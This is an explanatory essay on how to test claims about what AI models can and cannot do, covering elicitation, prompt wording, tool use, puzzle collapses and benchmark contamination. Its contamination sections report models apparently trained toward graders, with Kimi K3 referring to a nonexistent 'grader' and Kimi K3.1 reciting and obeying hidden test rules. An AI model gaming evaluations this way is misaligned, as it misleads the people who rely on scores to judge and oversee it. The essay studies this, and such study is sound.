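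A reader called it ill-formed and thought it was already out of date, since the little tricks that had worked on GPT-3 all failed on GPT-5. The reader also wanted to exclude counting the letters in a word, because an LLM receives text in chunks rather than individual letters. Lunt replied in January 2026 that LLMs still made farcical mistakes about once a day. In Lunt's example, Claude had insisted that the lines of an icon on a web page couldn't be thickened, and had suggested changing the old icon that the new one was supposed to match. The reader thought Lunt's request might have been unclear enough to confuse a person.

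The example may well show poor reasoning, but five-year-olds can't edit a web page's code at all, so they can't make this mistake. If such mistakes count, the prediction covers every silly error in any skilled job. But taken literally, the word "never" rules out almost every mistake, since some five-year-olds get almost any question wrong. And without an error rate, the prediction is nearly certain to come true, because a chatbot that answers ten million simple questions a day and gets one in a million wrong still makes ten ridiculous mistakes daily.

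Lunt stated other conditions only after someone objected. Lunt predicts that AI still won't drive well enough for car owners to leave the driving to it. The reader thought that AI already could, and Lunt, who is Canadian, asked whether that included a blizzard at night. Lunt also expects no important scientific breakthroughs from AI "except by accident", and told the reader that AI gets no credit unless it makes the breakthrough by itself. Both conditions are reasonable, but a condition stated after a challenge looks like an excuse, even if the speaker had it in mind all along.

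The claim about five-year-olds would not be hard to test. Researchers could read several hundred short questions aloud to a hundred children and keep those that at least 95 answer correctly. At the end of 2027, they would put each question once to a model Lunt and an opponent had named beforehand. Lunt would win if the model got more than 5% wrong, which would make it worse than the children. But this test would leave out the coding mistakes Lunt meets at work. To bet on those, Lunt would have to predict how often the model and a junior programmer each make a mistake that would get a person fired.

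## When a failure does not show inability

When Claude insisted that nobody could thicken the lines of a web icon, Lunt blamed the model and a reader blamed the request. They could have asked again in clearer words. Thickened lines would have settled the argument, but if Claude had failed again, the reader could have kept suggesting new wordings.

Success and failure count differently because "AI can do this task" means that AI succeeds under at least one fair way of setting the task. One success proves this unless luck, human help or a memorised answer explains it, whereas one failure rules out only the version somebody tried. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about getting the model of that name to write fiction, concludes that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The prompt is the text that the user gives the model.

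Taken literally, that rule would make it impossible to show that a system can't do a task, because there is always another prompt to try. In practice, a failure starts to count as evidence of inability once people have made a serious effort at elicitation, which means getting a system to show what it can do through prompts, tools, repeated tries and time to reason.

### Walking across the English Channel

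In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published in *The Economist* some absurd questions they had asked GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. They saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's flashy surface.

A forum user suspected that when GPT-3 answered nonsense questions, it was only playing along, as a student might in an exam. The user's prompt warned that some questions might be nonsense and told GPT-3 to answer those with "yo be real". This trick comes from *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a response to an earlier test in which GPT-3 had said that the sun has one eye. The user tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real one or a nonsense one. On the only attempt, GPT-3 sorted all nine correctly, four real and five nonsense. Random guessing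 would have a 1 in 512 chance of doing that.

Davis (2022) thought GPT-3 might be separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, so he tried questions that were unusual but made sense. He also allowed "I don't know" as an answer and put three examples in the prompt. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance but "certainly not reliable".

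Other people kept adjusting the test. One found that GPT-3 dismissed a genuine question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Another reran the first person's questions with a setting that generates twenty answers and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model. The answers were much better, although GPT-3 now dismissed the sensible question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

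The best objection to the reruns was that the prompt warned the model to expect nonsense. Someone who understands bridges and countries will notice, without any warning, that nobody can carry Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The warning might raise a model's expectation of nonsense from one question in 10,000 to one in three, so that the model needs much less understanding to reject a question. Hofstadter and Bender had found that GPT-3 didn't object to nonsense unprompted, while the forum user found that it could mostly recognise nonsense when told to look for it. Hofstadter and Bender's result doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked this ability, though the word "hollowness" suggests it did. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, users reported that it handled the published examples without a warning.

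### Working in one's head

An LLM does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If it must answer a long problem immediately, all the work has to fit within that limit. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can build on each one. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Anyone who tested that model by asking only for answers would have badly underrated it. Today's reasoning models write out steps without being told to, but a tester can still underrate them by choosing a version with reasoning switched off.

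Counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" is hard for LLMs for a different reason. Before an LLM processes text, software splits it into chunks called tokens and replaces each with a number. One common scheme splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The three numbers don't show how many *r*'s there are, so the model has to have learned the spelling of each token from other text. If the user puts spaces between the letters, each letter usually becomes its own token and the task gets much easier. LLMs have trouble reversing text for the same reason.

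The famous wrong answer, two, is therefore poor evidence that a model can't count. Models that gave this answer could generally spell the word out when asked, so they could have worked out the number but failed to use a suitable method. Choosing a method is part of many tasks, and a skeptic can fairly test it, as long as the skeptic doesn't call it a test of counting.

### Eight disks

The best-known dispute over output length began with a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents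 cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

The researchers took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and checked every move with a simulator. Reasoning models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to reason less, though they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The paper concludes that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

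Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Each move takes about ten tokens to write down, Lawsen pointed out, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which need 8,191. Some models had stopped partway, writing that the pattern continues and that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also noticed that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure how often models succeed.

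The objection about the river puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited it to fewer than six pairs. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the length limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. Stopping early could explain an unfinished answer but not an illegal move, and the simulator typically found the first illegal move around move 40 of 255. The models also failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

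Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials at each setting. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable river puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had far more difficulty with five pairs and a three-person boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry all the others across, so the larger puzzle has a longer solution that is easier to find.

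A solver that knows the method perfectly can still fail a long puzzle by making an occasional slip. If each move is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the number of moves.

| Chance that one move is right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
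| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

The first row looks much like the collapse that the Apple team found, although the solver is just as good at the thousandth move as at the first. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence that reasoning has broken down. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) overlooks this. The team tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, expecting real reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse. They found collapses, though GPT-5 Pro still solved about 80% of the puzzles overall. But their paper contains the same formula as the table, and by that formula a real reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes would collapse too.

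The slips probably aren't fully independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that a constant chance of error fitted their data badly. In their account, small inaccuracies build up over the length of a task until one of them changes the output. A formula with two adjustable numbers matched most results from about 200,000 prompts, covering three LLMs and eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three LLMs. This account also suggests why the Apple team's instructions didn't help, since a model that already has the method gains little from being given it again.

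If slips are the problem, checking each move should fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and has several LLM calls vote on each one. The system made more than a million moves without an error, so a prediction that AI can't solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles is false. The Apple team still had good evidence for the narrower claim that the models of early 2025 couldn't carry out a few hundred simple steps in one go without a mistake.

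### With and without a computer

Lawsen's 15-disk program solves the puzzle only if somebody runs it. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded such tools. They compare the test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the students understand.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured how much tools matter. Their models had to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step the model saw the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and had to name which three of twelve variables were in the next term, a choice with 220 possible answers. The more terms had been found, the more the model had to calculate before it could learn anything from the examples.

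| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

In a further experiment, two smaller models solved a step by running code and then had to do the next step without running code. The working program was still in their context, so they had a correct method, but they couldn't carry it out themselves and did no better than chance.

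Whether a test should allow tools depends on whether the claim is about the LLM alone or the whole product, as with Marcus's prediction about pictures. A test of the claim that LLMs can't keep track of a long calculation internally should exclude tools. The third row of the table supports that claim for two strong models from 2026.

### What ten failures prove

Testers often stop after one or a few failures. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with *n* failures.

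| Tries, all failures | The success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger numbers of tries, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*. After ten failures, a system's true success rate could still be 26%. At that rate, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten tries, and Alexander's picture bet required only one success in ten for each description. Claude Opus 4.8 had no successes in a hundred tries at 255 terms, so its true rate is probably below 3%. The model may have been doing no better than blind guessing, which would succeed about 0.5% of the time.

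The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. A thousand failures with a bad prompt show that that prompt almost never works, but another prompt may work every time.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

In early 2026 people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash their car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, with the distance set at 50 metres. Wunderlich's employer, Opper, sells access to many companies' models, along with services for improving the models' answers, so it has an interest in showing that the models need help.

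| Correct answers | Who |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 8 of 10 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 with reasoning |
| 71.5% | 10,000 people |
| 7 of 10 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 of 10 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 of 10 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4-1 without reasoning |

Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models in the last row. Ten failures can't establish that, and one of the 33, Perplexity's Sonar, had said "drive" in an earlier single run. Sonar's success proves little either, because there were only two possible answers and its reasoning was absurd. It argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

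Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better counterexample. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked it a version with the car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of several prompts. It never got the bare question right. It got 85% right when the prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, and 95% when the prompt also included details about the user and the car. The four headings don't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model was able to work that out itself but didn't when given only the question.

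*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures what the answer depends on by varying the wording and the distance for seven models and adding two similar errands, filling the tank and replacing a flat tire. Six of the models together got only 9 of 108 prompts right. As the distance grew, all seven shifted from recommending walking to recommending driving, in nearly the same pattern as for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. Hiding the distance moved all of them towards driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that a number in the question outweighs an unstated requirement. These experiments are more informative than a pass rate because they identify the mistake and predict where else it will occur.

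The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, did best in this test, with 16 of its 18 prompts right, but had been among the worst in Wunderlich's, with one out of ten. The two tests used different wordings and recorded the answer in different ways, and these differences were evidently enough to change the result.

### Competence and reliability

More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's survey chose to walk to the car wash. Nobody would conclude that they don't know the car has to be there to be washed. They were tapping one of two buttons in a quick survey, and some presumably didn't read the question carefully or thought it was about exercise.

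Psychologists describe this as a gap between competence, what someone knows or is able to do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction, and he recommended giving both the same constraints. In one of his examples, a vision system confidently labels images as objects when people see only meaningless patterns. The system has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given the same kind of choice often picked the machine's label. Wunderlich followed Firestone's advice by giving people the same question and the same two options as the models.

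A skeptic can accept all this and still object that performance is what matters to users. To add the right four headings, a user must already suspect that the question contains a trap. Even then, the headings may not work in a real product, where the user's question comes after a long set of instructions from the developer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of this on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the four headings alone, the model answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. With the same headings inside two longer prompts of the kind that products use, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other, and only two of those six answers also mentioned that the car had to be there.

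That is strong evidence of unreliability, and it would be wrong to dismiss it because a better prompt exists. It would be equally wrong to cite it as proof that the model can't reason about cars. Each kind of test answers its own question:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wording, many runs | How often will a typical user get a correct answer? |
| Best available prompt, tools and many tries | Can the system do the task at all? |
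| No tools, with plenty of room to reason | Can the model do the work by itself? |
| No hint that there is a trap | Does the model notice the problem unprompted? |
| Systematic changes to one detail | What does the answer depend on? |

A skeptic who thinks AI lacks an ability should let the other side write the prompt and choose the tools, so that nobody can blame a failure on how the skeptic asked. A skeptic who thinks AI is unreliable should settle on ordinary wording and a minimum success rate in advance, and try the question on people first. With a minimum of 95%, the public would have failed the car-wash test, while five of the models would have passed.

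## When the test is in the training data

A success can mislead as badly as a failure. If a model's training data included a question and its answer, a correct response may show only that the model memorized the answer. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data is called contamination. It is a particular problem for the least-impressive-task question, because a skeptic who answers in public publishes a test item that could end up in training data.

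### How a task gets into a model

Most contamination is probably accidental. Developers train AI on enormous amounts of text from the web, and some of that text contains tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks AI to fix real bugs in open-source software, where both the code and the programmers' fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the tasks. Models that had seen a problem also had an advantage when the tests checked for things the task description left out.

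Discussion spreads test items further. When someone posts a chatbot's silly mistake, readers reply with the right answer and an explanation, and others rephrase the question. Developers can search their training text for a test's exact wording and delete what they find, but the search will usually miss paraphrases and translations.

Developers also add examples to the training data on purpose. Once a mistake is famous, a company can have people or another model write hundreds of similar questions with correct answers. Fixing a mistake that customers complain about is not dishonest, but it may leave the cause in place.

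A model doesn't necessarily remember what it was trained on. ProgramBench tests whether an AI agent can write code that behaves the same way as a program it can run but not read. The original code is public, so models may have trained on it. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that a model trained on the code could still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. Vetto has an interest in defending its own version of the test, but the argument is sound, because LLMs that have learned a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other.

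### Recall, practice and skill

Two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300 ÷ (60 + 70), or about 2.3 hours. A model can get this right in three ways, and changing the problem helps show which one it used.

| What the model relies on | New speeds and distance | Cars driving away from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of this problem and its answer | Probably wrong | Probably wrong |
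| Practice on thousands of problems like it | Right | Often wrong, because the model still adds the speeds and divides |
| General skill at working out what is happening | Right | Right: they never meet |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares practice to muscle memory. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it can solve the next one by following a familiar pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "benchleaking", which is training on a benchmark's test items, and "benchmaxxing", which includes training on similar examples and guessing what the grader will reward.

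Whether success after practice counts against a skeptic's prediction depends on what the skeptic predicted. If the prediction was that AI would not solve problems about approaching cars, a model that solves all of them after heavy practice shows that it was wrong, just as an accountant who has done 10,000 tax returns can do tax returns. Recalling one published answer would not refute the prediction in any interesting way. If the prediction was that AI can't reason about unfamiliar situations, even the practised model's success is only weak evidence against it.

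Heavy training on benchmarks sometimes shows in a model's behavior. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with coding scores close to those of the best American models, did only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on most of the company's biology tests. Kimi K3's reasoning also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none. Those references are hard to explain without a lot of training on graded tests, though the lower biology scores could simply mean that the model knows less biology than programming.

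### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on the midterm from his autumn labor economics course. A colleague had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students, and Caplan suspected enthusiasts of showing only the best output. Matthew Barnett then offered to bet on fast progress, which he had bet against nine months earlier.

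Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan marks it as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if it gets at least an A- on five of the six. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who may replace the exam with an earlier one. Caplan relied on a base rate rather than a particular theory of what AI lacked. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised.

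OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. One of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, gave it the same midterm, and Caplan graded its answers at 73, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately for *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and graded GPT-4's answers at 66, also an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan writes that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years.

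He first suspected that his own blog post about the exam had got into the training data, but several knowledgeable friends told him that GPT-4 had no new training data. OpenAI had said that the great majority of the model's training data ended in September 2021, a year before the exam.

GPT-4's answers support the friends, because it made mistakes that a model reciting Caplan's answers would not have made. Six of the questions asked whether a statement was true or false, and why. In both runs GPT-4 answered "false" when asked whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages if it did nothing for quality, while Caplan's answer was "true". It also got the question about credit markets wrong in Gray's run, but right in Barnett's.

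Caplan still wanted a cleaner test, so he gave GPT-4 the midterm from a new public policy course, for which he had never set an exam before (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas and declared that this was "the real deal".

The second exam rules out the leak that Caplan was worried about, because no copy of it had been published for GPT-4 to learn from. It also makes it less likely that the first A was luck. But GPT-4 could still have learned the methods from similar questions in its training data. For example, one question asked how large a population must be before a 1% loss in everyone's quality of life for a year outweighs 800,000 life-years saved. GPT-4 received full marks for dividing 800,000 by 0.01 to get 80 million, a kind of calculation that is common in textbooks.

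Two of the six questions also asked what Caplan thinks, and he has published a great deal. If familiarity with his writing had been the main reason for GPT-4's A, it should have done best on those two. It scored almost the same percentage on them (25 of 30 points) as on the others (49 of 60). ChatGPT was probably trained on much the same economics but got a D on the first exam, so having the material in the training data was evidently not enough for an A.

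Caplan's marking could still have been biased. He knew which paper was the AI's and had $500 at stake, but both gave him a reason to be harsh, which makes the A more believable. A reader complained that he was taking points off for political disagreement. He had taken five points off an answer about universal basic income, partly because GPT-4 missed that the "real point" of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is a bad idea.

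Good marks from Caplan also didn't mean that GPT-4 could do economics in general. *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, published at about the same time, describes another economist's exam. For one question, students had to work out what a grocery monopoly would charge and then how many families the higher prices would drive out of town. GPT-4 said the monopoly would keep its price at $2 a pound, when the correct answer was $47.50, then said there wasn't enough information to answer, and scored zero. Each half of the question is standard, but few textbooks are likely to combine them, so training on similar questions would have helped less.

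Caplan did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, it will get at least five A's out of six with probability 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶, or 89%. That leaves Caplan with an 11% chance, close to his estimate. Neither man appears to have announced a settlement since, and the deadline is two years away. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) credits Caplan with more than 20 public bets and no losses.

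The bet's terms protect well against leaks, perhaps by accident. The bet uses Caplan's six most recent midterms, so most of the questions did not exist when he and Barnett agreed to it. But the protection depends on whether Caplan publishes the exams before the AI is tested. He often posts his exams with model answers, and the terms do not exclude exams he has posted.

### Models that recite the test

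Caplan had to ask his friends whether his exam had leaked, but researchers can check some models directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment on four base models, which are LLMs trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new problem, then let it keep writing after it answered.

Some of the models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the official solutions and even the typo "examble". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. The researchers counted an item only if the whole question and its official answer both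 matched, so these items were almost certainly in ERNIE's training data.

It is less clear how much the leak raised ERNIE's scores. The researchers recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. These figures are useful as a penalty but not as an estimate of ability, because ERNIE could presumably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. Its results on the remaining items are more informative. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked problems right and 86% of the others. Either the leak helped only a little, or ERNIE had also learned many of the problems that it didn't recite.

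Models can also reveal a test's marking scheme. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, and the results are marked with tests that the agent never sees. The same paper summarises work by Schaeffer and Räuker, who found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from those hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, as though they had been in its instructions, while the previous version never did. In the paper's own repeat of this work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

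Some of these could be good guesses. In one task, which was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact range the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices. It may have guessed them, since music textbooks give similar ranges. But guessing doesn't explain why Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict it.

Such clear cases are unusual, and most companies don't release their base models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination was consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and degrees of access to the model. The paper uses this finding to argue that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do. But the finding also means that a skeptic who blames a particular success on contamination often can't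 prove it.

Comparing models also doesn't show whether contamination raised a score. *Reasoners or Translators* (2026) estimates contamination on a tax-law test at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 95% of one type of question correctly. For the older GPT-4.1, the figures were about 30% and 86%. Newer models have usually trained on more recent text and are also better at most things, so Gemini might have scored higher even without contamination.

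### Cars driving apart

The most common check is to rewrite known problems and see whether scores fall, which requires no access to the training data. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the strongest did barely worse. In the same year Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, to vary the details automatically. Changing only the numbers could lower a model's score, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

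The following year, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, told their problem writers not to rely on changing the numbers, because LLMs coped well with that. They instead collected simple puzzles, mostly from blogs and children's books, and changed a phrase or so in each so that the usual method would fail. The cars that drive apart are one example. The writers produced 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, and each model attempted every problem five times.

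| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered problems, with an instruction to read them literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80% | 25% | 29% |

The models' scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points. Models that reasoned at length did better than others on the original problems but not on the altered ones. Some altered problems had no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 identified fewer than a tenth of these as unsolvable.

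A person asked when two cars that set off in opposite directions will meet might reasonably assume a misprint. The last column of the table shows how the models scored when the prompt guaranteed that the problems were correct and asked for a literal reading. The average score was still 47 points below that on the originals, so assumed misprints can explain only a small part of the fall, though o1 did gain 11 points with this prompt.

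The results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 often applied a practised method without checking that it fitted, but poor evidence of how much their scores were inflated in general. Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading LLMs could already solve, then had people alter them to defeat the usual solution. Choosing both sets of problems this way would produce a large gap between the scores on them for almost any solver that ever makes mistakes.

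The newest results come from programming. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, to make MaxxBench. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in November 2026 in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, each fall could easily be off by several points. These falls are much smaller than those in 2025, but the tasks and the kind of change differ too much for the comparison to be good evidence of progress.

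### Why the score fell

Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects concerned. This limits contamination, which makes leaked answers a less likely explanation for the result. The models may still have practised on similar tasks, or on these ones after they came out. Alternatively, the altered tasks may be harder because they add a requirement that the models can get wrong.

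The same doubt applies to comparisons between old tests and new ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that some mid-range models' scores on the older benchmark were inflated. That may be true, but Haiku may also have scored zero because DeepSWE was too difficult for it, since even the best model at the time scored only 70%.

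Researchers can separate the two explanations by including a model whose training ended before the original test came out. That model can't have learned the items, so any fall in its score must have another cause. If it loses 14 points and a newer model loses 15, leakage is unlikely to explain either drop.

People are also a useful comparison, because some alterations fool them too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Yan's altered problems similarly put one unexpected detail in a familiar story.

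To measure this, testers can give the original problems to one group of people and the altered ones to another. If people's scores fell from 90% to 65%, that 25-point drop would leave 31 points of o1's 56-point drop to be explained by something peculiar to the model. This subtraction is rough, but without human scores, readers may attribute the whole drop to a defect of machines. The comparison can matter a lot, since more than a quarter of the public got the car-wash question wrong.

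Failure on a published problem is more informative when the model has probably seen the answer, because unfamiliarity is then unlikely to explain the failure. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), most of what an old, leaked benchmark can still reveal is in the few hard items that haven't leaked. This is a problem for anyone asking for the least impressive task AI cannot do, because people copy easy and amusing questions most.

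### Keeping a test clean

The simplest defense is a held-out test, one whose items the testers keep unpublished. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, works this way, and so do the hidden puzzles in the ARC contest. But then nobody else can inspect the test. If a skeptic announces that AI failed 18 of 20 secret questions, an optimist can't tell whether the questions were ambiguous or the marking was wrong. Skeptics have the same problem when an optimist reports a success on a secret test.

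Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) takes its tasks from the private code of real companies, which licensed it for the purpose, so neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. Private code is hard to obtain, however, and the benchmark has only ten tasks. Running each task many times makes a model's score on those ten more precise, but a single unusual task can still move the total by up to ten percentage points, and readers cannot judge whether that task was fair.

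Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include any audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists. That would help with large public benchmarks. In a private dispute, both sides can let a third person read the secret questions. Before the test, the skeptic can also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, which is a short code that anyone with the file can compute but that doesn't reveal its contents. When the skeptic releases the questions after the test, the optimist can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them.

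A secret test also stops being secret when somebody uses it. Most of the strongest models run on their makers' computers, so the maker receives every question. The maker may have promised not to train on the questions, but the tester usually can't check. Testers can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own machines, but then they can't test the models that matter most to the dispute. It is safer to use each question only once. Someone with 60 questions and a four-year prediction could use 15 a year.

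Newly written questions avoid the problem while they are new. They take time and skill to write, and the writer has to keep the difficulty constant so that scores from different years are comparable. Software can produce variants with much less effort by filling in templates. These variants protect against a model recalling memorized answers, but they do very little to prevent training on questions from the same template from raising its score.

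Dated questions come from something that happened after the model's training ended, such as this year's school exams. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* mentions models that did well on GSM8K but then badly on a newly released Hungarian secondary-school exam. Someone outside the dispute has already written and checked an exam like that, so neither side can have slanted it. But an exam stays fresh only until the next models come out, the tester needs to know when a model's training ended, and a model with web access can look up the answers. The new exam may also be harder than the older test, as the Hungarian one probably was.

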